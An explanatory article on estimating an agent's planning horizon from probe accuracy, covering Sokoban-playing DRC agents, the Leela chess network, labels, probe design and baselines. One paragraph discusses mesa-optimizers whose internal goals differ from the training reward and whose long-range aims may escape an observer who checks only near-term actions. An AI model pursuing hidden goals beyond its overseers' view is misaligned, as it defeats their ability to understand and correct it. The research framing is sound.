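# Measuring an agent's planning horizon from probe accuracy over future steps

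## Planning horizons, probes and the agents studied

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it looks when making a decision. Suppose two chess players make the same capture, one because it wins a pawn and the other because it leads to checkmate two moves later. The second player has the longer horizon, but you can't tell from the move alone. Researchers have therefore started to look for the horizon inside trained neural networks. They train a small classifier (a probe) to predict from a network's internal activity what the agent will do some number of steps later, and see how far ahead the prediction still works. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) did this with a network that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

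Researchers use "planning horizon" for at least five quantities, so whether 50 steps is the network's planning horizon depends on which quantity is meant.

### Five meanings of "horizon"

Some agents have a planning horizon set by their designer. These agents use an explicit model of the environment to generate a sequence of future states, called a rollout, which starts from the current state and stops after a fixed number of steps. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) ran one such agent, I2A, with rollouts of 15 steps. The rollout length doesn't show how many of those steps the agent uses, since it might ignore everything past the third. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a related quantity, the effective planning window, as the smallest number of steps an agent must look ahead in a given task to act optimally.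 This is a property of the task, and an agent can easily look less far ahead than the task requires.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has a second horizon, set by the discount factor γ. A reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) describes the choice of γ as fixing an "effective horizon" far beyond which the agent neglects rewards. The length of this horizon is usually taken to be 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, and *POMRL* (2022) uses this form. Taufeeque and colleagues trained with γ = 0.97, which gives a horizon of about 33 steps.

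Rewards beyond step 33 still count, however. A reward 50 steps away keeps 0.97^50, or about 22%, of its weight, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 33. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoids a fixed cut-off at that point and uses the number of steps that cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For this kind of discounting, that number is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.97, it is 99 steps for ε = 5% and 152 steps for ε = 1%, which is longer than the 120 steps Taufeeque and colleagues allow for an ordinary level. A 50-step prediction is therefore compatible with a 33-step discount horizon. The two numbers also measure different things, because the discount is part of the training objective and an agent trained with γ = 0.97 could in principle act without planning.

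Psychologists usually infer planning depth from behaviour. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* acknowledges that planning depth has no unique definition, and measures it as the number of "gems" on a grid, from one to eight, that a person plans to collect in advance. Its problems are designed so that always walking to the nearest gem leads to a dead end. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* reuses a model of experienced human players of a four-in-a-row game, whose fitted settings correspond to a search about five moves deep. Such estimates depend on the assumed model. If a player evaluates positions better than the model does, the fit can compensate by overestimating the player's depth.

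Large language models can consider positions more than one move ahead in a game yet give them almost no weight when choosing a move. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs the tree of future positions that models consider in their written reasoning, then tests which part of the tree best predicts the move they play. For every model tested, a myopic account, which uses only the positions one move ahead, predicted moves better than an account that uses the whole tree. On turns where the two accounts disagreed, only the myopic one was right 1,236 times and only the full-tree one 512 times. Human players show the reverse pattern.

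The same gap can exist inside a network, so the last two meanings need separate names. The *decodable horizon* is the largest number of steps ahead, k, at which a probe meets a stated accuracy standard. The *causal horizon* is the largest k at which changing the represented future event changes what the agent does now.

A decodable horizon depends on the standard used to measure it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports probes that predict the token (roughly, the word) k places ahead in ordinary text written by language models. Their accuracy falls steadily with k, and at k = 8 it matches that of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. By that standard, the decodable horizon in this text is shorter than eight tokens. Many earlier studies of language models could not have estimated a horizon this way because the probe's designer fixed k beforehand, as *Detecting and Characterizing Planning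 in Language Models* (2025) points out. Probe performance also does not always decline clearly with distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes training a separate probe for each distance to predict the network's own later internal state. The errors were so similar across distances that the result was inconclusive.

Either of these horizons can be longer than the other. In a Sokoban level with a single corridor, a probe may predict the box's route far in advance because the walls allow no other, whether or not the agent used that information. A simple probe can also miss a future event that the network acts on, if the network represents that event in a complicated form.

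### Probes and their scores

A network turns its input into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers called activations. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent in which each layer's memory holds 32 activations for every square of an 8 × 8 board.

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier one can train on a network's activations. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the activations g by a list of weights w_c and adds up the products to get a score w_c · g. It then picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues used linear probes to predict, for each square, in which direction the agent would next move onto it (UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT) or whether it would NEVER do so again. With five answers and 32 activations, such a probe has only 160 weights. That is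 too few to work out Sokoban solutions by itself, so when the probe succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the computation.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is the obvious way to score a probe, but it should be compared with chance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests probes that must predict all of a grid-walking agent's next N actions. The best probe is right 66% of the time for N = 1 and 7% for N = 5. Random guessing among four actions would be right 25% of the time for N = 1 and 0.1% for N = 5, so the probe is well above chance in both cases despite the fall in accuracy.

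Accuracy is also misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. The agent never revisits most squares of a Sokoban board, so a probe that always outputs NEVER will be right most of the time without using any information about the future. The F1 score avoids this problem because it is computed separately for each answer. If the agent will move up onto ten squares, and the probe marks eight squares UP, six of them correctly, then its precision for UP is 6/8, its recall is 6/10, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.67. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores over all answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

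Bush and colleagues compared two probes that look almost equally good on NEVER alone but differ widely in macro F1. The baseline probe, which took the raw board square as input instead of the agent's activations, scored an F1 of 0.90 on NEVER, 0.23 on RIGHT and 0.00 on the other three directions, for a macro F1 of about 0.23. The probe on the agent's third layer scored 0.98 on NEVER and around 0.8 on each direction, for a macro F1 of about 0.85.

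Researchers do not always compute F1 the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues treat each pair of a case and a possible answer as a separate yes-or-no question and compute one F1 over all the pairs, so their 86% for box directions is not directly comparable to a macro F1 of 0.86.

The last common score is AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold for a "yes" varies. An AUC of 0.9 means that the probe ranks a randomly chosen square where the event will happen above a randomly chosen square where it won't nine times in ten; 0.5 is chance. AUC needs no fixed threshold, so it suits cases where researchers read a single activation without training anything. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used it this way on the Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Among other results, they found a group of activations with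 an AUC near 1 for the agent's next action but not for any later one.

### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It cannot pull a box, push two at once, or push one into a wall. The version used here has four boxes and four target squares, and the player wins when every box is on a target. Because boxes cannot be pulled, some pushes cannot be undone. A box in a corner away from a target stays there, and the level is lost even though the player can keep moving for another hundred steps. The game is useful for studying planning horizons because a push that looks like progress can rule out the solution much later, so an agent that plays well on hard levels has some reason to represent distant events.

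Nearly all the Sokoban results use levels from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez and colleagues generated in three grades. The *unfiltered* levels come straight from a random generator. For the *medium* set, they trained a small network, wiped its memory at every step, and kept only levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the *hard* set, they trained a stronger network on easy and medium levels and kept 3,332 medium levels that it also failed to solve in ten attempts. In this literature, "hard" therefore means hard for an earlier network of the same family. Hard levels don't necessarily have long solutions, although length and difficulty tend to increase together. Half of the unfiltered training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer, so they often have no event 50 steps ahead to predict.

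### The DRC agents

Guez and colleagues also introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), the agent that most of these studies analyse. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next, and its memory is a grid that matches the board. Each update of a square draws mainly on the neighbouring squares, while a shortcut spreads summaries of the whole board more quickly. This layout lets a probe predict something about a board square from the activations at that position alone.

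DRC(D,N) stands for a stack of D layers that the agent runs through N times before each action. Each pass through the stack is called a tick. DRC(3,3) makes three ticks per environment step, so it applies nine layers in sequence before each move. The agent is model-free, meaning that it learned from rewards without being given the rules of Sokoban or a search procedure. Guez and colleagues found that it still behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved about 5% more medium levels when they forced it to stand still at the start. Taufeeque and colleagues use the term *thinking step* for a step on which the agent sees the same observation again and its chosen action is not carried out.

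Two groups then trained their own DRC(3,3) agents, and it's easy to run their findings together as if they concerned one network. Both agents learned from the 900,000 unfiltered training levels with a discount of 0.97, but they differ in other ways that could affect a horizon:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2.003 billion |
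| Observation | symbols, 8 × 8 squares | image, 10 × 10 including the outer wall |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Levels used to test the main probes | unfiltered | hard, without the first five steps |

The second agent received eight times as much training and a penalty ten times as large for each step. The last row matters at least as much for any comparison, because the two groups evaluated their probes on levels of very different difficulty.

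### Leela

The other main agent studied is Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies only the network, which takes one board position and returns a probability for every legal move. Even without search, the network plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

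Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, where a language model has one for each token of text, and information can pass between any two squares. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on their squares. A probe based on that guess predicts the player's own next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy on selected puzzles.

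In chess, a ply is one move by one player, so that move is the third ply, counting the one about to be played as the first. Unlike the DRC agents, the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues probed keeps no memory between moves, so any looking ahead it does must happen in a single pass through 15 layers.

### Plans and searches

If a probe can read out an agent's future moves, the agent has something like a plan, but the probe doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore distinguish plans from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model m can recover the action a_k at a later time k from the present activations z_t and a supposed future state s_k (in symbols, a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k)), and if editing z_t changes the agent's actions to match. A search generates several complete or partial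 plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

They found strong evidence that the DRC agent has a plan and concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They could not find a representation of the value of competing plans, and the thinking time the agent needed for a level had little relation to the work a standard search algorithm needed for it. Bush and colleagues, however, saw their own agent extend routes forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, and drop routes that turned out to be blocked. They thought this resembled a parallel search from both ends.

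The 2025 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues moves the first group closer to the second. They traced the weights that extend routes from both ends and found that obstacles trigger a negative signal that travels back along a route and erases it. When two routes for a box are equally good, the network represents both for the first few ticks, until the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. This is a crude form of competition between partial plans, and it makes the earlier "no search" finding hard to maintain without qualification. The question remains open for Leela, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

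Guez and colleagues raised a case that makes the distinction seem less important. If a network is trained to imitate a planner and succeeds almost perfectly, should a definition of planning exclude it because it has no explicit look-ahead inside? Leela comes close to being such a network, since it was trained on the results of tree searches by an earlier version. The distinction matters little for measuring a horizon, because the estimate concerns the length of the plan, and an agent that compared a thousand routes can have the same decodable horizon as one that considered a single route.

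Measuring the planning horizon is useful to people concerned with the goals that trained systems acquire. They worry that a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning, may have a different goal from the one that training rewarded. How far ahead the agent plans affects how much this difference matters. An agent that looks 50 steps ahead can give up reward now for something much later, and an observer who checks only its next few actions may not see what it is working towards. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC agent is a mesa-optimizer, and they report a harmless mismatch between its goal and the training reward. Training penalized the agent for every step, but the activations that hold its plan do not represent the plan's length. The agent still tends to take the shorter route, because a shorter route usually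 connects the box to its target first.

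## Choosing what the probe must predict

Before training a probe, a researcher has to decide what it should predict about the agent's future. A *time-indexed label* records what happens exactly k steps from now, such as whether the agent moves left on its fifth step. A *place-indexed label* records what happens at a given square the next time something happens there, whenever that is. Bush and colleagues tried both on the same Sokoban agent. The time-indexed probes found little information about its future moves, while the place-indexed probes recovered most of its route.

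### Both labels on a small level

Take a room with three columns and three rows, in which the top left corner is a wall:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | wall | floor | target |
| 2 | floor | box | floor |
| 3 | floor | floor | player |

The box has to go right and then up. It can't go up first, because the player would then need to stand on A1 to push it right. So the player walks round to A2, pushes the box to C2, walks back underneath it and pushes it up onto the target. This takes seven moves: LEFT, LEFT, UP, RIGHT, DOWN, RIGHT, UP.

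Time-indexed labels list these moves by distance, with k = 1 for the move the player is about to make:

| Steps ahead (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first move | LEFT | LEFT | UP | RIGHT | DOWN | RIGHT | UP |
| After the first move | LEFT | UP | RIGHT | DOWN | RIGHT | UP | none |

Bush and colleagues used two place-indexed labels, which they call concepts. *Agent Approach Direction* is the label described earlier, the direction in which the agent will next move onto a square, or NEVER. *Box Push Direction* gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square, or NEVER. In the small level they look like this:

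| Square | A2 | A3 | B2 | B3 | C2 | C3 | A1, B1, C1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Approach Direction, before the first move | UP | LEFT | RIGHT | LEFT | UP | RIGHT | NEVER |
| Agent Approach Direction, after the first move | UP | LEFT | RIGHT | DOWN | UP | RIGHT | NEVER |
| Box Push Direction, before and after | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER | UP | NEVER | NEVER |

The first move doesn't change the player's plan, but it changes six of the seven time-indexed labels. It changes only one place-indexed label, the one for B3, which the player has just stepped onto and will next enter from above.

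An agent would have to shift its whole plan at every step if it stored the plan as a list of upcoming actions, but could leave it almost unchanged if it stored it as a map of directions. That may be why a network with a memory shaped like the board learns to use a map. Taufeeque and colleagues later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that their own Sokoban network stores box routes by place. Certain activations are strong at a square when the agent is going to push a box from there in a particular direction.

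### Predicting the action k steps ahead

Bush and colleagues tested directly whether their agent keeps a list of upcoming actions to carry out in order. If it did, its activations should represent "the action to take in one step", "the action to take in two steps" and so on. They trained linear probes to predict each of the agent's next 10 actions.

Bush and colleagues gave each probe the entire memory of one layer (2,048 activations), because the action at a given time depends on the whole board. With five possible actions (the four moves and standing still), each probe has 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the probes they used on single squares. The baseline probes received the whole observation instead. They scored all the probes by accuracy, because no single action dominates the way the label NEVER does for squares.

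The probes on the agent's activations beat the baseline, but not by a large margin. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not represent these labels linearly, and they rejected the hypothesis that it plans by forming a sequence of actions to execute one after another. (The experiment leaves open a more complicated code that a linear probe can't read.)

According to Bush and colleagues, the probes beat the baseline because they pick up some information from the agent's map of directions. The probes can't simply read the actions off the map, because it is usually unclear which of the planned paths the agent will follow.

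The small level has this problem on the first move. The player stands on C3 and could follow either of two arrows on the map, LEFT on B3 or UP on C2. LEFT is correct, and the arrow on C2 belongs to the seventh move. After the first move the player again has two choices, LEFT onto A3 and RIGHT onto C3. A person can work out the order by noticing that the box has to reach C2 before the player can push it up from there. Finding the action five steps ahead would require following five arrows in turn from the player's position and choosing correctly at each fork. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't do this.

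The same agent's place-indexed labels are much easier to decode. Probes on single squares of the second layer reached a macro F1 of 0.86 for Agent Approach Direction and 0.93 for Box Push Direction, against 0.23 and 0.25 for baseline probes given the raw square. These scores aren't on the same scale as the action probes' accuracies, so the fair comparison is each probe's lead over its own baseline, which is large for the place-indexed probes. Someone who had run only the action probes and required a clear lead over the baseline could easily have concluded that the agent had almost no decodable horizon.

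A macro F1 of 0.93 averages over events one step away and events thirty steps away, so researchers still have to sort the predictions by distance before they can say how far ahead the probe works.

Bush and colleagues also tried dropping the directions from their two concepts, so that the probe only had to predict whether the agent would visit a square again (or push a box off it again). The scores rose only mildly, so the agent represents the direction of travel as well as the squares it will use. They then reversed the concepts, so that the probe had to predict the direction in which the agent would *leave* a square and the direction in which a box would *arrive*. The single-square probes did moderately worse on the agent's exits and slightly worse on the boxes' arrivals. Bush and colleagues had expected this from the rules of the game. The agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto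 that square, in the same direction and at the same moment, so the two original concepts agree wherever a push happens (B2 and C2 in the small level).

### What a place-indexed probe gets for free

A place-indexed probe's task is easier than it might seem, because the probe doesn't have to predict the future state. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan by a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), where the simple model m takes the future state s_k as an input. For a probe on a single square, the square stands in for s_k. The probe has to predict which way the agent will be going if it comes to that square, and it can do so correctly without any information about when the agent will come or what it will do first.

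Suppose the player in the small level steps left to B3, returns to C3, and then carries on as before. Its moves are now LEFT, RIGHT, LEFT, LEFT, UP, RIGHT, DOWN, RIGHT, UP. Five of the seven time-indexed labels before the first move change, while all the place-indexed labels stay the same.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly near the start of a level. A time-indexed probe would have to predict these delays as well as the route. The order in which the agent pushes boxes can also matter to such a probe. If two boxes have separate routes, Box Push Direction is the same whichever box the agent pushes first. But if the agent hasn't yet decided which to push first, it has no definite action ten steps ahead for a time-indexed probe to find.

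Their 50-step result uses a place-indexed label. The probe had to predict the right direction at the right square, but not that the move would come after 50 steps. The researchers got that number from the recorded episode.

A short plan can therefore produce a long horizon in steps. In the small level, an agent could store only two arrows, RIGHT on B2 and UP on C2, and a probe would correctly predict a push seven steps away, even though the other five steps are walking. A place-indexed horizon is a sensible measure of which consequences the agent has already settled on, because the final push is part of the plan however long the player takes to get there. But it overstates how far ahead we can forecast where the agent will be at a particular time.

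### Later visits to the same square

A place-indexed label also omits later events, because it records only the next event at each square. The player in the small level crosses B3 twice, first moving left and later moving down. Before the first move, the label for B3 is LEFT, and the move down, five steps ahead, is not on the map. The agent might represent that move, but a probe trained on this label cannot show this.

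A level on a full-size board can last 120 steps but has only 64 playable squares, so Agent Approach Direction can record at most 64 of the moves in the longest episodes. Distant moves are the most likely to be hidden, because the agent has had more time to cross the same square beforehand. Anyone who measures accuracy at 50 steps must either leave out the hidden moves or compare them with a label that describes an earlier visit. This problem affects Box Push Direction less, because boxes usually leave a square less often than the player enters one. Neither push in the small level is hidden.

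### Labels from what the agent went on to do

Both kinds of label come from the agent's behaviour, so researchers can assign them only after the episode ends. Bush and colleagues point out that this makes their concepts unusual, because most concepts in this kind of research, such as the number of empty targets on the board, depend only on the input. Theirs also depend on the agent's weights and on what it has seen earlier in the episode, since its memory affects what it does next. When they followed the agent through training, they had to record new episodes and train new probes at each checkpoint, because a half-trained agent moves differently from a finished one.

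The agent's future was not random, because Sokoban has no randomness and Bush and colleagues had the trained agent always take its highest-scoring action. If the agent had sampled its actions from its own probabilities, as it did during training, even a perfect reading of its plan would sometimes have given the wrong answer.

A probe can also read the agent's plan perfectly and still be marked wrong because the agent doesn't follow the plan. Suppose the agent in the small level plans to push the box right and then up, but mistakenly pushes it left onto A2, where it gets stuck. The label for B2 is now LEFT and the label for C2 is NEVER, so a probe that found the original plan in the activations is marked wrong on both squares. The agent then keeps moving until time runs out, and these moves also become labels. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their agent walks in cycles once a level is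 lost, so a failed episode can supply many labels that have little to do with any plan for solving the level.

Changes of plan have a similar effect. Taufeeque and colleagues show a level in which the probe first predicts that the fourth box will go down and right. The agent later takes that box another way, so the early predictions count as errors. The researchers describe these predictions as plausible alternatives and think the agent revised its plan. If so, the probe correctly predicted the plan the agent had at the time.

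These errors probably make the decodable horizon shorter than the plan the agent had at the time. They should also be more common at longer distances, because the agent has more time to change its mind before a distant event. Accuracy may therefore fall with k either because the agent hasn't planned that far or because it has and will later revise the plan. Researchers could partly separate these two causes by checking whether the probe's prediction for a square changes before the event happens. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming, which should remove many of the early revisions. Their result therefore describes an agent that has already had some time to plan.

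Leaving out failed episodes would help too, but it would bias the test towards levels the agent finds easy.

### Box moves and agent moves

The agent's own steps are harder to predict than the movements of boxes. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues measured an F1 of 72.3% for the agent's directions and 86.4% for the boxes'. Bush and colleagues also found lower scores for the agent (0.86) than for the boxes (0.93).

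The likely reason is that the agent has more freedom when walking than when pushing. On open floor, it can reach a square two columns right and two rows down by any of six equally short routes, and the choice seldom matters. A push usually has to go in one particular direction. The agent's route between two pushes also depends on which box it moves next, so uncertainty about the order of the boxes affects the agent's steps more than the boxes' routes.

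Part of the gap in the first group's results may come from the label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their label as the direction the agent takes *from* a square, which sounds like the exit direction that Bush and colleagues found harder to decode. But they also say their concepts are the same as Bush and colleagues', so the wording may just be imprecise.

The 50-step figure is for box moves only. Taufeeque and colleagues focus on boxes because the sequence of box movements contains most of what one needs to solve a level, which is a fair reason to call that sequence the plan. But only two of the seven moves in the small level are pushes, and a horizon for pushes doesn't show how far ahead the agent has fixed the other five.

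### The best move and the agent's own move

A researcher could run a solver on each level and use the optimal moves as labels instead of the agent's own moves. This avoids the trouble with failed episodes, but a successful probe would then show only that the activations contain information about the solution, which the agent might not follow.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the difference would be obvious. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, so the agent has to push the box out of the way first. Without extra thinking time, the agent solved none of the levels. A solver's label for the near box would always be the push that clears the entrance, while labels from the agent's behaviour would record whatever losing moves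 it made. A probe could therefore predict one set of labels well and the other badly, and only the agent's own moves are evidence about its planning horizon.

The agent solves nearly all the easy levels, so the two sets of labels mostly agree there, although the agent may choose a different solution from the solver's. This agreement makes the problem harder to notice. The same problem arises with chess puzzles, where the obvious label for a future move is the move in the known solution.

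### Labels for other agents

Place-indexed labels suit Sokoban partly because nothing on the board moves unless the agent moves it, so an open route stays open while the agent waits. In a game with moving enemies, whether a square is safe depends on when the agent arrives, so a useful plan may need to include timing. Bush and colleagues mention evidence in slides from a talk that a DRC agent plans differently in Mini PacMan. They call this planning "dynamic-horizon" and "forward-facing" but give no details, so it is only a hint that the right label depends on the game.

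A poor label can hide a plan, so a failed probe is weak evidence of a short horizon until researchers have tried other labels. Poor labels also seem easy to choose. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several AI research systems the trained Sokoban agent and the question behind Bush and colleagues' study, but not the study's results. They counted how many of the study's 11 main findings each system rediscovered. Their own system, in which six AI agents choose research directions independently and share what they find, recovered 76% on average. The four systems they compared it with recovered between 6% and 19%, and almost nothing about how the Sokoban agent forms its plans or whether it acts on them. Using the research records, Du and Chung trace part of this failure to unsuitable probing targets that the systems chose early on.

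## Choosing the probe, its inputs and its baseline

The board at the start of a Sokoban level already determines every move that Bush and colleagues' trained agent will make. A large enough network could in principle predict those moves from the board alone, however far ahead. A horizon estimate is therefore evidence about the agent only if the probe is too weak to compute the moves itself and a similar probe without access to the agent's computation predicts them less accurately.

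### Linear or nonlinear

A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers, so it can combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't. This usually lengthens the decodable horizon, but sometimes only because the probe does computation that the agent didn't do. A linear probe can't follow the arrows on the Sokoban agent's map to find the action the agent will take five steps ahead, but a large nonlinear probe that reads the whole board might learn to. The time-indexed horizon would then look longer even though the probe, not the agent, had worked out the order of the moves.

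A linear probe has the opposite fault. It misses information that the network stores in a more complicated form. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much this matters in ELMo, an early language network. It made little difference for labelling each word's part of speech, where a linear probe was right 97.2% of the time and a probe with one hidden layer 97.3%. For finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the best nonlinear probe reached 93.9% and a bilinear probe 89.0%. A bilinear probe multiplies pairs of activations, and Jenner and colleagues used this type for chess.

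Extra capacity doesn't always raise a probe's score on new data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares linear probes with one-hidden-layer probes on small sequence models, and in the cases it lists, the hidden layer changed accuracy by between −0.055 and +0.048. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, two-layer probes were better than four-layer probes at reading an agent's next moves after it had reasoned in writing. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes weren't solving the navigation task themselves, since more layers should have helped if they were. This is fairly weak evidence, because a four-layer probe may do worse simply by overfitting its training data.

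### One square or the whole board

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the activations at a single square (1×1, with 160 weights) and on the 3×3 patch around it (1,440 weights). Their baseline probes received the same window of the raw board. Averaging the F1 scores they report for the five answers gives these macro F1 scores:

| Label and window | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
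| Agent Approach Direction, 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent Approach Direction, 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box Push Direction, 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box Push Direction, 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The wider window roughly doubled the baseline's score but added only 0.01 to 0.08 to the scores on the agent's activations.

The baseline gains more because a single raw square gives it so little information. A square has only seven possible contents, such as a wall, an empty target or a box, and the 1×1 baseline has to make the same prediction for every square with the same contents. It never predicts UP, DOWN or LEFT. Its precision on RIGHT is exactly 0.2707 for both labels, which suggests that it predicts RIGHT wherever a box is not yet on a target. The two labels always agree on those squares because the agent can only enter a box's square by pushing the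 box. A 3×3 window also includes any target next to the box and the walls that rule out some pushes.

The agent's activations at one square already contain much of what a wider window would add to the probe's input, because information can cross the whole 8×8 board in the nine layers that the agent applies before its first move.

Bush and colleagues also tried 5×5 and 7×7 windows, which need 4,000 and 7,840 weights. The agent's scores again rose very little compared with the baseline's, and they concluded that the agent stores each label at the matching square. Their results support this best for box pushes in layer 2. In layers 1 and 3, the 3×3 window closes about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score for box pushes, so the neighbouring squares seem to add information there.

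A wider window makes the horizon longer if the probe has to reach a fixed score, but it can make the horizon shorter if the probe has to beat the baseline by a fixed margin. For box pushes in layer 2, for example, the probe's lead over the baseline falls from 0.68 to 0.42 with the wider window. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if their probes had the same window.

A probe sometimes needs to read more than one square. In Mini PacMan, a maze game with ghosts that chase the player, Bush and colleagues probed another DRC agent for the squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. Widening the probe from 1×1 to 3×3 hardly improved predictions of whether the agent would visit a square, but it greatly improved predictions of the direction. They couldn't tell which of two explanations was right. The agent may spread the direction over neighbouring squares, in which case a 1×1 probe underestimates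 what the agent represents. Or the agent may store only the visits, in which case a 3×3 probe could work out the direction from the trail of visited squares and so overestimate what the agent represents.

### Which layer, and when

The choice of layer makes little difference in the DRC(3,3) agent once the window is 3×3, but it can matter a great deal in other networks. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(9,1) agent, which has nine layers and one tick per step. They could robustly decode its box pushes only from layers 6 to 8, and its movements only from layers 8 and 9. They also probed a 24-block ResNet, which has no memory. Box-push probes improved up to about the tenth block and movement probes up to about the sixteenth. Both got worse after that, so probing only the last block would have underestimated the ResNet's horizon.

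Researchers can avoid choosing a layer by joining the activations of all layers into one input. For the DRC(3,3) agent, this would only increase a single-square probe's weights from 160 to 480. The horizon estimate then covers information held anywhere in the network, so it tends to be longer, but it no longer shows where the plan is. If researchers instead report the best layer, they should choose it using separate levels from those used to estimate the horizon. Otherwise, the best of 24 scores will partly reflect luck, especially at long distances, where there are few examples.

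Probe accuracy also depends on when the activations are taken. The probes on the navigating language model decoded its next one to four moves better after the model had written out its reasoning, but decoded longer sequences better before it had. For seven-move sequences, the probe on the earlier activations got 3.8% entirely right, compared with about 0.006% for guessing. Using only the later activations would have missed some of the long-range information.

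### One probe for all distances or one for each

A place-indexed label doesn't specify how many steps ahead an event is, so Bush and colleagues could train one probe on near and far events together. Such a probe fits the most common distances best. Their 3,000 training episodes produced 106,600 states, or about 36 per episode, so events 50 steps ahead must be rare, and errors on them barely affect training. If the agent represents distant events more faintly or in a different form, a shared probe will underestimate the planning horizon.

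A separate probe for each distance, as in their test of the agent's next ten actions, can adapt to that distance. But it can also learn a shortcut that works only at that distance, and the longest distances have the least data. With place-indexed labels, a researcher who trains a probe on events exactly 50 steps away also has to select squares where an event does happen after 50 steps. This removes the answer NEVER and makes the task easier than the shared probe's task.

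### Regularisation and splitting the data

Regularisation discourages a probe from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Bush and colleagues used a small amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but it can't have mattered much for a probe with 160 weights and almost seven million labelled squares. Larger probes need more careful regularisation. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, then the most popular method, did not reliably stop nonlinear probes from memorising, even though it randomly switches off units during training. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points. Too much regularisation will shorten the measured horizon, because a probe needs large weights to pick up a weak signal, and signals about distant events are probably the weakest.

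The way researchers split their data can lengthen the measured horizon considerably. Successive states in a Sokoban episode are almost identical, and so are their place-indexed labels. If a researcher pools all the states and puts a random fifth in the test set, almost every test state has close neighbours in the training set, and a probe with enough capacity can recognise the level and repeat the labels it saw in training.

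This leak inflates the scores most at long distances. If the agent will push a box off a square in 30 steps, the label for that square stays the same for the next 30 states, so a memorised answer stays correct for all of them, whereas an answer about the next step goes out of date immediately. Bush and colleagues avoided the problem by training on episodes from one set of levels and testing on 1,000 episodes from another. Their five training runs per probe gave nearly identical scores, so the probe's random starting weights make little difference, but these runs don't measure how much the scores would vary with different levels.

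### Raw observation and untrained network

The raw-observation baseline shows how much a probe of the same kind can predict from the board. But a linear probe on the raw board is a weak baseline. It can add up the evidence from a wall and a target, but can't adjust its prediction for the combination of the two. The current board also contains no information about the agent's earlier moves, which the agent's memory may record.

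An untrained network is often a stronger baseline. It has the same architecture as the agent but random weights, so it mixes information from neighbouring squares and earlier steps without having learned to plan. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on an untrained network labelled parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. Most of what looked like learned grammar was thus available without the training. (The untrained network did receive ELMo's trained representations of single words.)

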